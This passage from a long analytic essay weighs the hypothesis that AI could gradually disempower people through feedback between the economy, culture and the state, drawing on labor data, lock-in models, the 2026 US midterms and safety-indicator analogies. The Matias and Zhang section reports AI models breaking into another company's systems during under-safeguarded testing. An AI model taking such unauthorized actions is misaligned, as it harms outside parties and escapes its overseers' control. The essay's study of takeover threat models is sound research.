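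The Canadian evidence that AI is displacing people is weaker still. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment had generally grown whatever an occupation's exposure to AI. They could not tell whether recent changes came from AI or from other causes, such as demographic shifts and trade tensions with the United States. CityNews summarized a later hiring study by the agency in its headline, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Head Topics, another news site, reported that youth hiring had also fallen in Canadian jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a broader weakness in the job market.

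These studies broadly support the third premise for people who already have jobs and experience, but they are less reassuring about how people gain that experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over the routine, easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring beginners. A firm that hires no beginners for ten years may still have excellent senior staff, but like the benefits office in the earlier example, it will have few people to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar problem even before AI can do the work. If students and employers believe that machines will soon do a job, they have less reason to spend years learning or teaching it, which weakens human competition.

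Employees' share of national income has also fallen. In December 2026, International Business Times reported that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter. That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The share had been declining since long before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain most of the fall. Kulveit and colleagues describe a labor share that stayed near 60% for over a century, but the gap between the two figures does not measure a recent drop, because employee compensation leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work, while broader estimates of labor's share include it. Pay can also rise while its share falls if total income grows faster, so the figure alone does not show that American workers are near a turning point.

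### Weak AI or slow adoption?

People may still have their jobs because machines cannot do the work, or because employers have not yet put capable machines to use. The employment figures fit either explanation. If machines cannot do the work, people are competitive and stay protected until AI improves. But if employers have been slow to adopt capable machines, some workers would already lose an open competition and are protected by that delay.

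Weak capability is a less convincing explanation than it was a few years ago. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which AI systems matched or outperformed professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day. But a mathematical problem has a precise statement and a solution that a computer can check, whereas much of an office manager's job is noticing what needs doing and persuading other people to do it. A proof also doesn't show that a machine can repair a roof or lift a patient.

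Adoption is far from complete. Census Bureau figures reported by Fortune in December 2026 show that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. Genre and Parpais (2026) found a much higher rate in France, where 67% of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI early in the year. The figures are not directly comparable, since the French survey left out the smallest firms. They also don't measure how much work AI does, because a company counts as a user whether it drafts a few emails with AI or runs its whole accounts department on it. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry, still described firms' adoption as modest in June and gave this as one reason nobody can yet determine the total effect on jobs.

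The French survey suggests that firms now find it easier to buy AI software than to benefit from it. Only 31% of the firms using generative AI had already seen productivity gains, and 38% of firms named a lack of use cases as the main obstacle to using it more. A lack of use cases could mean that AI is not good enough for the firm's work, or that nobody there has worked out how to reorganize the work around it. Reorganization can take a long time. Paul David, the historian of QWERTY, showed that American factories needed about four decades to gain much from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and machine layouts.

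What limits automation probably differs by type of work. For programming and much other work with text, the main limit now seems to be slow adoption, while for nursing or plumbing it is still what machines can do. This matters for the six-step argument because slow adoption has both benefits and risks. It gives people time to adapt, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and in Korinek and Suh's model it gives capital time to accumulate, which supports wages. But it may also leave a growing number of people in jobs that machines could do. If a recession or a cheaper AI product led many firms to automate those jobs at once, the result could resemble the fourth scenario, in which automation suddenly outpaces the growth of capital.

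### Comparative advantage

Economists' standard reply to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do is comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, there will be some work that people can do while giving up less other output than the AI would. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draft 100 contracts or 20 lesson plans, and a person can draft 2 contracts or 1 lesson plan. The AI gives up 5 contracts for each lesson plan it writes, while the person gives up only 2. Total output is therefore higher if the person writes lesson plans and leaves the AI more time for contracts.

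This shows that people would still have work, but not that the work would pay well. No school would pay a person more for a lesson plan than the AI's price. In a competitive market, that price is about a twentieth of the cost of running the AI for an hour. If that hour costs $400, the person can earn up to $20 per plan. If it costs $4, the person can earn at most 20 cents. Comparative advantage protects wages only as long as AI capacity stays expensive. The worker in the illustration still had a job after the collapse, but earned a tenth of the earlier wage.

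Some demand for human work may not depend on the price of machines. People may keep paying to watch human athletes, or prefer a human nurse at a deathbed, however good machines become. It is unknown how much of an economy these preferences could support, and they would have to survive in a culture that AI systems also help shape.

### Owning the machines

Another objection is that even if wages collapse, people would not be disempowered, because they could live as shareholders in an AI economy and direct it through what they own. In the illustration, output is still 10 after the collapse, and 9 of that goes to the machines' owners. A worker who owned all nine machines would have the same income as just before the collapse. Korinek and Suh's model has a single representative household that owns both the labor and the capital, so the collapse in wages does not make that household poor.

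Millidge (2025), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, accepts that this could happen and that it may be close to the best outcome for humans. But Millidge doubts that ownership can keep people in charge when they contribute little else. In Kulveit and colleagues' summary of the argument, owning capital is not enough to keep power during rapid technological growth. The English landed aristocracy, for example, began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

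The example of the aristocracy supports part of the argument. Aristocrats owned land, while the new fortunes came from factories, so they might be more like people who own office buildings today than people with shares in AI companies, who own part of the new source of wealth. Many aristocratic families also stayed rich for generations, and the entrepreneurs who overtook them were human too. The aristocracy's loss of power was relative and spread over more than a century, and most of its members had time to adjust.

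Millidge's argument is stronger where owners do not understand what they own. A shareholder who cannot follow a company's decisions can still sell the shares or vote to replace the managers. But if all available managers are AI systems, and the shareholder relies on another AI system to judge them, the shareholder may receive dividends but have little influence over the company. Kulveit and colleagues add that some AI systems might come to own themselves in practice.

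Ownership is also very unequal. In the illustration, the collapse shifts nine tenths of all income from the worker to the machines' owners, so a person who owns no machines loses nearly all their income. Governments could tax the owners and share out the proceeds. But citizens would then rely on a state that no longer needed their taxes, much as they do in the oil monarchies, and the owners could use their wealth to gain political power and resist the tax.

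### Protection by law

The law could also keep people necessary. Korinek and Suh consider what happens if society reserves some jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, although machines could do them. If there are enough of these jobs, labor stays scarce and wages can keep growing even when full automation is technically possible.

The illustration suggests that reserving tasks for people could be worthwhile at first. If the law reserves 12% of tasks, automation stops at 88% and the wage stays at 8.3 instead of falling to 1. Output is also 8.3 instead of 10, so the society gives up a sixth of its potential output to keep the wage more than eight times as high. But the loss grows as machines accumulate. With 99 machines instead of nine, full automation would yield 100 units, while the reserved tasks would still hold output at 8.3, so the society would give up more than nine tenths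 of its potential output. Real economies are less rigid because they can rearrange work around a bottleneck, but Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation to protect wages sacrifices a growing fraction of output.

Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to hold only for a while, because the more a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and countries that keep the rules may fall behind countries that don't. They still propose some as a stopgap, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, and stress that lasting protection would need international coordination. But some costly rules have survived strong competition. Rich countries kept their bans on child labor while trading with countries that had none, partly because voters came to see the practice as intolerable.

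A reserved job does not guarantee its holder any influence. A court could keep all its judges at full pay while AI systems read the evidence and drafted the rulings. If the judges signed the drafts without being able to tell a good ruling from a bad one, the law would protect their wages but not their influence over the rulings.

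## Feedback between the economy, culture and the state

A law that reserves judgeships for people protects human judges only as long as legislators keep it. If companies that sell AI to courts grow rich enough, they can pay for campaigns to repeal the law, and repeal would make them richer still. The fourth step of the argument is that a structural catastrophe needs this kind of feedback, where people's loss of influence in one part of society causes further losses elsewhere. Whether these losses die out or keep growing depends on how strong the feedback is.

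### Feedback gain

Feedback gain is the size of one round of an effect divided by the size of the round before. Suppose firms in a region replace 1,000 workers with AI and spend part of the savings on lobbying for looser rules. The looser rules let them replace another 500 workers, and the savings pay for more lobbying, which lets them replace another 250. Each round is half the size of the one before, so the gain is 0.5. If this pattern continues, the total approaches 2,000 workers, twice the number replaced in the first round.

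For any gain g below 1, a disturbance of 1 adds up to

total = 1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

At a gain of 0.9, the total is 10. At 1.05, each round is larger than the last, so the total grows without limit, or in practice until firms have no workers left to replace.

| Gain | Total after 2 further rounds | After 10 | After 50 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
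| 0.9 | 2.71 | 6.86 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 1.05 | 3.15 | 14.21 | 221 | no limit |

After two further rounds, the totals at 0.9 and 1.05 differ by about 16%. An observer whose measurements could be off by 10% in either direction could not tell whether the process will stop. If each round takes two years, the time between American congressional elections, two further rounds take four years, about as long as ChatGPT has existed.

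When an effect passes through several systems, the gain of the whole loop is found by multiplying the gains of its links. Suppose that a 1% rise in AI companies' income increases their political influence by 0.6%, and that a 1% rise in influence increases their income by 1.5%. The loop's gain is then 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9. It would rise to 1.05 if better lobbying raised the second figure to 1.75, and fall to 0.45 if angry voters halved that figure to 0.75. Weakening any one link therefore weakens the whole loop. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

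A gain below 1 can still be unsafe. In the earlier example of 100 firms, a lead of 20 adopters was enough to make the shift self-sustaining. A process that starts with 3 firms and has a gain of 0.9 would pass that point before it could die out.

### People and an AI that learn from each other

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) derives the threshold for feedback between people's beliefs and an AI that learns from them. In its model, everyone estimates the same unknown number, such as how often a medicine causes side effects. In each round, every person makes a new measurement, which contains some random error. People combine their own measurements with the AI's current estimate, and the AI combines everyone's estimates.

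The trouble comes from counting evidence twice. Someone tells the AI that the rate is probably 10%, and the AI uses that estimate in its answer. The person reads the answer, mistakes it for independent confirmation and becomes more certain. The AI then learns from that greater certainty and passes it on to everyone else.

How far this goes depends on how much participants trust each other's estimates. A trust weight of 1 means a participant trusts another's estimate as much as their own, and a weight of 0.1 means they count only a tenth of its stated certainty. The trust matrix is the table of these weights. Its spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue) is the factor by which each round of sharing multiplies the group's certainty in the long run, excluding new measurements. If the radius is below 1, everyone's estimate approaches the truth, but if it is above 1, shared certainty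 grows faster than the evidence and the group settles on a wrong value.

With one AI and N − 1 people who talk only to the AI, a belief needs two rounds to travel from the people to the AI and back. The gain of the full loop is the square of the spectral radius:

gain = (N − 1) × (AI's trust in each person) × (each person's trust in the AI)

With 100 people and trust weights of 0.1, the gain is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so any mutual trust above 0.1 is enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues ran the equations 15 times at each of three gains. At 0.9 the estimates approached the truth. At 1.0 they also approached it, but with too much confidence. At 1.1 every run settled on a false value.

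This is less serious than it sounds, for two reasons. First, Qiu and colleagues concede that people give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so having many users does not automatically push the gain above 1. If an AI treats a million users together as equal to itself in reliability, each user gets a weight of one millionth, and the gain equals the weight that people give the AI. The gain then exceeds 1 only if people trust the AI more than their own evidence. Second, the wrong value may be close to the right one. The final belief is a kind of average that gives early measurements the most weight, and with 100 people making independent errors, it would usually be much more accurate than any single measurement. The greater danger is that the group becomes too certain to respond to new evidence. If the medicine's manufacturer changed the formula, the group might never notice.

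The basic model also assumes that trust never falls, however badly the AI performs, and that nobody notices the double counting. Qiu and colleagues say that two forces work against lock-in, fact-checking by people and some AI abilities that do not come from human opinion. For instance, an AI trained with a program that checks mathematical proofs gets corrections that no user's beliefs have influenced. Qiu and colleagues leave open how these forces would interact with the feedback.

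They also tested whether the same thing happens with opinions in ordinary language. A small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played both 100 people and the authority those people consulted. The starting opinions came from a debate forum on Reddit and covered four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority summarized everyone's views and the simulated people updated their own. Diversity fell on all four topics, and opinions gathered near one end of the scale. But the simulated people were instructed how much to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence. They were also all copies of one model, whose own leanings may have pulled them in the same direction.

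The paper's evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models, held through a third-party website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If the models were feeding users' ideas back to them, variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn down when a model version trained on newer human data replaced an old one.

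Variety in these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes, although results on other measures were unclear for one of them. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures indicated a loss of variety after version changes, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in ability and style as well as training data, so people may have started using it for different things. The subjects people raise with a chatbot also reflect their beliefs imperfectly. The study gives reason to look for such feedback, but it does not establish that the gain is close to 1.

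### How the systems could weaken one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence can spread between the economy, culture and the state through the same channels that people usually expect to keep them in check. Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but for decades tobacco companies used their money to influence both government policy and public attitudes toward smoking. The companies now investing heavily in advanced AI include the owners of most of the largest social media sites, which give them a means of influencing what the public thinks of AI.

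Restraint also works badly if the same pressure acts on every system at once. Suppose the economy, culture and the state each have a one in ten chance of failing people. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of all three happening together is one in a thousand. If they share a cause, such as the advantage of replacing people with cheaper AI, the chance could be as high as one in ten.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that using one system to repair another may only move the problem, for example when a government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Suppose a government collects 100 a year, 80 of it from workers. If it treats people so badly that a tenth of the workers emigrate, it loses 8. After automation, it collects 95 from AI companies and 5 from citizens, and pays citizens 50. If a tenth of the citizens then emigrate, it loses 0.5 in taxes but saves 5 in payments. The payments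 protect people from poverty, but they also give the government a financial reason to want fewer citizens, and it can now threaten to stop the payments.

A government that protects citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they may see and read. Giving voters more direct control over the government would limit that power, but it would make the government more vulnerable to whatever is manipulating the voters.

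The problem may depend on how the harm is repaired. Noema's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* distinguishes redistributing income from what it calls the pre-distribution of wealth, which gives people a stake from the start. A government can cut a benefit in its annual budget, but it would have to confiscate property to take away shares that citizens own. That is harder, though a government that no longer needed its citizens might still do it. Pre-distribution would also require a large change in ownership, since by Noema's figures the richest 10% own 93% of all equities.

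These mechanisms are plausible, and some have precedents, but listing them doesn't show that the total gain exceeds 1. Kulveit and colleagues themselves describe interactions between the systems that would slow AI down, such as a new cultural stigma against an industry, which can ruin its ability to hire talented people.

### Small harms that weaken a society

In the disempowerment hypothesis, people may remain prosperous while they lose influence. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a more violent outcome. Under its accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions interact and wear down a society's ability to absorb shocks, until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Most writing on existential risk from AI instead concerns what the paper calls decisive catastrophes, in which a superintelligent system destroys humanity or permanently cripples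 it in one abrupt event.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake recordings have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People already distrust one another and the news, which makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A society with working institutions and some mutual trust might have survived the same blackout.

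Kasirzadeh depicts the path to collapse as a zigzag, with local recoveries while the whole system becomes more fragile. Suppose someone circulates a fake recording in which a mayor orders an evacuation. The town hall exposes it and everyone is home by evening, so the harm is local and recoverable. But suppose each such hoax also causes 5% of the residents who still trust official warnings to stop trusting them. After ten hoaxes, about 40% of the town would ignore a real warning, even though the town had recovered from each hoax within a day.

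If this is right, present harms help cause a later catastrophe as well as being a sign of it. Preventing a hoax would make the town safer by preserving some trust, whereas if hoaxes were only a symptom of weak defenses, preventing one would leave the town as vulnerable as before. Counting recoveries would also be little use, because the count doesn't show whether the town is as resilient after each hoax as it was before.

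Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, gives financial crises as a real example. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, and the system absorbed these shocks until reserves had fallen too far. In Vredenburgh's account, the easy early recoveries helped cause the crisis by removing the pressure for stricter rules.

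But harms can also leave a society stronger. Regulators tightened trading rules after the Flash Crash, and a town that had suffered two hoaxes might start confirming evacuation orders by telephone. Kasirzadeh does not measure whether AI harms so far have weakened or strengthened the institutions they affected, and leaves the modeling and the search for critical thresholds to later research. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that humanity has survived earlier collapses by pointing out that today's societies are far more connected, as the worldwide disruption from COVID-19 showed. Those connections also helped scientists develop vaccines within a year, so they may not make recovery harder overall.

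### Conflict and resistance

In a critique published in August 2026, Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh count only feedback that reinforces the danger, so that society in their scenarios slides toward catastrophe with hardly any effective opposition. This is slightly too strong, since Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and mentions in passing that negative feedback might at some point fail to contain an escalating process. But neither paper examines how strong these opposing forces would be, and any estimate of the gain depends on their strength.

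People have rarely accepted disruptive technology passively. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks people whose jobs AI threatens may be better able to resist than earlier workers, because many are highly skilled professionals who know how to organize. Their grievances could also combine with others, such as anger about surveillance.

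People's expectations can change what happens. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. But if enough people expect AI to make them powerless, they may prevent that outcome. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such anticipation becomes strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. That could happen years before any AI is capable of what people fear.

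Countries will also respond differently. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, China's ruling party tightly controls companies and public debate, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary rules. Jedlička therefore doubts Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". If even one large region kept human-led ministries, people elsewhere could compare its results with their own. A country that wanted to return to human-led work could also hire people from that region to teach it.

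Modest resistance could be enough to contain a small gain. If resistance canceled a tenth of every round, a gain of 1.05 would fall to 0.945, and a disturbance that would otherwise grow without limit would level off at about 18 times its original size. If it canceled half, the disturbance would only about double. A gain of 1.5 would be much harder to control, because resistance would have to cancel more than a third of every round to stop the growth.

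Jedlička's critique also shows that the six-step argument is one-sided. Its premise is that today's field evidence comes too early to show the danger because conditions will change, but the same evidence may also come too early to show how strongly people would resist. Revolutions have often surprised even the people who took part in them, so the public's apparent calm about AI is weak evidence that it would stay calm if wages collapsed.

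Kulveit and colleagues have a partial reply. A state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it could put pressure on the government, and it would depend less on police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. As Jedlička notes, this is almost the only form of conflict they consider. The reply also applies only after states have acquired such systems. If people resisted effectively before then, the state might never acquire them.

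Resistance can also strengthen the process it opposes. In one of Kasirzadeh's examples, a government expands surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds by expanding it further. Rivalry between countries can have a similar effect. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 5% a year while the other limits AI and grows at 2%, the cautious country's share of their combined output falls from 50% to 36% in 20 years. The cautious country could still be a pleasant place to live, but its government would face growing pressure to drop the limits, especially if the faster country spent its extra income on weapons.

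Jedlička concedes much of this. The machine breakers had little lasting effect, and a government that crushes a revolt may entrench the arrangement the rebels opposed. Societies have escaped earlier technological traps, but this does not guarantee that they will escape this one, since only those that survived can look back on their record. Events might also follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. The critique therefore weakens the idea of a smooth, uniform slide more than the idea that people could end up without influence.

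### The 2026 midterm elections

The US elections of November 2026 tested part of this dispute, because AI companies' money and public anger about AI both played a role. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* had listed about $100 million of AI-industry political money among its warning signs. Leading the Future started with about that much in August 2025. It is a network of super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Its largest donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The network wanted light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, adds that AI super PACs aimed to punish legislators who pushed for state rules.

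This looks like the start of the loop between wealth and political power that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but the industry was divided. Public First, a rival network with substantial backing from Anthropic, campaigned for stronger safeguards.

Their largest fight was over the Democratic congressional primary campaign of Alex Bores, who coauthored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found from election records that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, later counted more than $8.1 million spent against Bores and about $15 million spent supporting him. Bores lost, although his supporters had spent nearly twice as much as his opponents. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so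 Leading the Future did not gain an obvious ally.

After the primaries, the networks pulled back. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, and campaign finance experts attributed the retreat to the public's growing dislike of AI. The most the industry spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

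The loop has a gain above 1 only if political spending brings in enough new income and influence to support a larger round of spending. The opposite seems to have happened in these elections. Spending by AI companies made voters more suspicious of the candidates who benefited, and the companies then avoided close races. Jedlička criticizes the scenarios for leaving out this kind of opposing feedback.

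Election results are an incomplete measure of influence, however. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, but Democrats did well across the country for many reasons. Money spent on safe seats cannot change who wins, but it may still give donors access to the winner. What happened to Bores may also have deterred other state legislators from writing AI laws. And companies can influence laws without winning elections. In December 2025, almost a year before the vote, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in a headline that New York's governor "guts" the RAISE Act, though the headline does not establish how much industry pressure contributed.

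Public resistance was clearest against data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Voters decided against them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. The measures were local and spread over ten states. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity bills, land use and local control among the voters' concerns.

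The opposition also reached state politics. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes Texas Democrats campaigning on the issue in races at every level. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that may cost the state a projected $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, had called for halting construction until legislators agreed on restrictions. Here the growth of AI caused visible problems, and people voted to slow it.

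Both sides would have expected some resistance at this stage, when American governments still need people's taxes and work. Kulveit and colleagues predict that resistance will lose force as people become less necessary, while Jedlička expects it to grow as AI harms more people. One election cannot show which trend will be stronger.

The ballot measures also limit delegation to AI less than they limit construction. A county that rejects a data center may only move it to the next county, and the people who voted against it can keep using a chatbot that runs elsewhere. An AI company could meet many of these voters' objections by paying for its own power plants and building in an empty desert, and ministries could then hand over as many decisions to AI as before.

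## What mild harms can tell us about a catastrophe that has not happened

Voters have rejected data centers, the Pentagon replaced Claude within about seven months, and few conversations with Claude show severe potential for harm. We would expect this if people were going to keep their influence over the economy, culture and the state, but the early years of a slow and permanent loss of that influence might look much the same. How much the record should reassure anyone depends on how likely it would be in each case.

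### How much a mild record should change the odds

If a medical test comes back positive for nine in ten sick people and nine in ten healthy people, its result is no evidence of whether a patient is sick. An observation helps distinguish two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other.

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that civilizational lock-in is coming. They look at the record and find mostly mild harms. They estimate that the chance of such a record was 0.90 if lock-in is coming and 0.95 if it isn't. Out of 1,000 societies in this position, 100 would be heading for lock-in, and 90 of those would have a mild record. So would 855 of the other 900. Lock-in is therefore coming in 90 of the 945 societies with a mild record:

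P(lock-in given mild harms) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%

The record has hardly changed this person's mind. But suppose a society heading for lock-in would probably have shown more serious signs by now, so that its chance of a mild record was only 0.30. Then 30 of the 885 societies with a mild record are heading for lock-in, and the probability of lock-in falls to about 3.4%.

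Someone who sees today's episodes as the first stage of lock-in would choose different numbers again. They might think that AI ministers and industry lobbying, though their effects have been mild, are more likely in a society that is losing control than in one that will keep it. The same record would then raise their estimate of the probability of lock-in.

| What the person believes | Chance of today's record if lock-in is coming | Chance if it is not | Probability of lock-in after seeing the record |
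|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in would still look mild at this stage | 0.90 | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| Lock-in would have shown graver signs by now | 0.30 | 0.95 | 3.4% |
| Today's episodes are early signs of lock-in | 0.95 | 0.80 | 11.7% |

A different starting probability would change the results but not the disagreement. People who began at 50% would end at about 49%, 24% or 54%. The alarmed and the reassured mostly disagree about whether the first number is closer to 0.90 or 0.30, and nobody can look it up because no society has yet gone through lock-in by AI.

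The number also depends on how fast lock-in would happen. Suppose the original 10% consists of 5% for a fast version, which would be complete within ten years and should already have done visible damage, and 5% for a slow version that would take fifty. If the chance of a mild record is 0.30 under the fast version and 0.90 under the slow one, seeing a mild record lowers the probability of the fast version to 1.6% and that of the slow version only to 4.9%. So field evidence can make fast lock-in much less likely while barely changing the probability of slow lock-in.

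The mild years may all have had the same cause, for instance that people could still do the work themselves. In that case, the tenth year adds little to what the first few showed. If instead the years were independent and each supplied the evidence in the first calculation, ten of them would lower the 10% to about 6%.

### Why the record leaves out the worst cases

Nobody can be sure that a harm is recoverable until someone has recovered from it. Suppose AI causes 100 harms this year. The people affected recover from 70 within a year, from another 20 within ten years, and never from the last 10. A researcher who lists only the resolved cases at the end of the first year will find 70, all of them recoveries. The other 30 are still open, and nobody can yet tell the slow recoveries from the permanent losses. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends before every patient has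 recovered or died. They keep the unresolved patients in the count, which here would give 70 recoveries out of 100 so far.

This bias is only partial for individuals, because permanent local harms eventually enter the record, as some of the Dutch families' losses did. But the record cannot yet include a case in which humanity as a whole permanently lost its influence. It would contain no such case today whether that loss were impossible or twenty years away.

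The record has other gaps. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, takes its cases from news reports, so it contains whatever journalists found newsworthy. A chatbot insulting a customer makes the news, but a ministry gradually running out of people who can write a policy does not, because it doesn't happen on any particular day. They also observe that people can usually trace a transport accident to a faulty product, whereas research on the harms of social media remains contested after years of work. A gradual loss of influence would probably be at least as hard to trace as those harms.

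Even the companies that build AI may not know what has gone wrong. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI tested its models with too few safeguards, and the models broke into another AI company's systems. Other developers then found similar incidents at their own firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. The number of known incidents rose because people started looking, which shows that the earlier count was too low but not that the missing incidents were serious. But news coverage can make AI look worse than it is, since reporters seldom write about the millions of uses that go well.

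### When small failures predict large ones

Engineers who want to know how a bridge will behave under a 30-ton truck can first drive lighter trucks across it. If 10 tons bend the deck by one centimeter and 20 tons bend it by two, a good guess for 30 tons is three centimeters. This guess is reliable only if the same mechanism is at work throughout and there is no threshold in between, such as a load at which the steel gives way and stays bent. Measurements taken well below that threshold don't show where it is. They also wouldn't show that the river was washing away the foundations, because that is a different mechanism.

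Both conditions are doubtful when people extrapolate from today's AI harms to lock-in. In the example of the 100 firms, a survey would have found satisfied firms and no harm on either side of the tipping point. The mechanism may also differ. Someone who regrets using AI for a dating message wanted to save effort, while a ministry that replaces its staff with AI may be under pressure from rival ministries or from its budget. Regret gives the individual a reason to stop, but the ministry's accounts would not show it a similar reason.

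The fifth and sixth steps of the argument, that the record understates the risk and that it misleads about the risk's shape, need different remedies. If people report only a third of the harms, an analyst can multiply by three. But if wages rise before they collapse, multiplying the wage figures won't reveal the coming collapse, so researchers have to measure something else.

### A good record on the wrong measure

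On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had significantly reduced injuries to individual workers in the preceding years, and that this improvement had given the company "a false sense of confidence" that its refineries were safe from major accidents.

The panel distinguished personal hazards from process hazards. Personal hazards include slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process hazards include leaks, corrosion and excess pressure, which can cause fires and explosions that kill many workers and people living nearby. A company can prevent falls with better boots and handrails while its pipes corrode. A declining injury rate was therefore about as likely in a dangerous refinery as in a safe one, and should hardly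 have changed anyone's estimate of the risk of an explosion.

Small failures of a more relevant kind did occur. The refinery had two other fatal incidents in 2004. The panel found that BP did not make sure staff at its American refineries investigated near misses on time. According to a Department of Energy advisory on the findings, the company tracked some measures relevant to process safety, but relying on injury rates made it harder for the company to see the risk. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the official investigation, also treats the measurement of process safety as a key issue. The Board called on BP's executives to improve incident reporting and adopt new indicators; it did not conclude that small failures are useless as warnings.

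The panel was appointed because the refinery exploded, and hindsight makes warnings easier to find. But the panel examined all five of BP's American refineries and found similar weaknesses in each, including tolerance of serious departures from safe practice. This makes it less likely that the panel saw weaknesses in the Texas City records only because it knew about the disaster. It also means that a refinery can have these weaknesses for years without a comparable explosion, so even with the right indicators, people could have estimated the probability of an explosion but not its date.

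The rates of distortion in chatbot conversations may resemble BP's injury rates. They measure harm to one person at a time, and a developer could lower them by training its assistant to flatter users less, even while offices kept losing people who could work without an assistant. Whether the comparison holds depends on how much the harms to individuals and to institutions share causes. If the habit of letting an assistant decide carries over from private life to paid work, the conversation data would be better evidence about institutions than the rate of workers' falls is about the risk of an explosion.

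In aviation, small failures can be very good evidence of how a disaster could happen. In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their air traffic clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same area and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Since 1976, NASA has run a national system that lets pilots and controllers report such incidents confidentially, and regulators usually waive penalties for honest mistakes that people report promptly.

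The near miss was informative because it had the same cause as the crash, and the two outcomes differed almost entirely by luck. Investigators can also work backward from a crash, finding out which small failures came before it and then looking for those failures on other flights. Refinery inspectors can do the same with past explosions, but nobody can do it with civilizational lock-in because there is no completed case to start from. Matias and Zhang call for independent reporting of AI incidents, which would give researchers a fuller list of small failures. Researchers would still have to use theory, or partial comparisons such as oil states, to work out which of those failures matter for lock-in.

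### Repairs that remove the warnings

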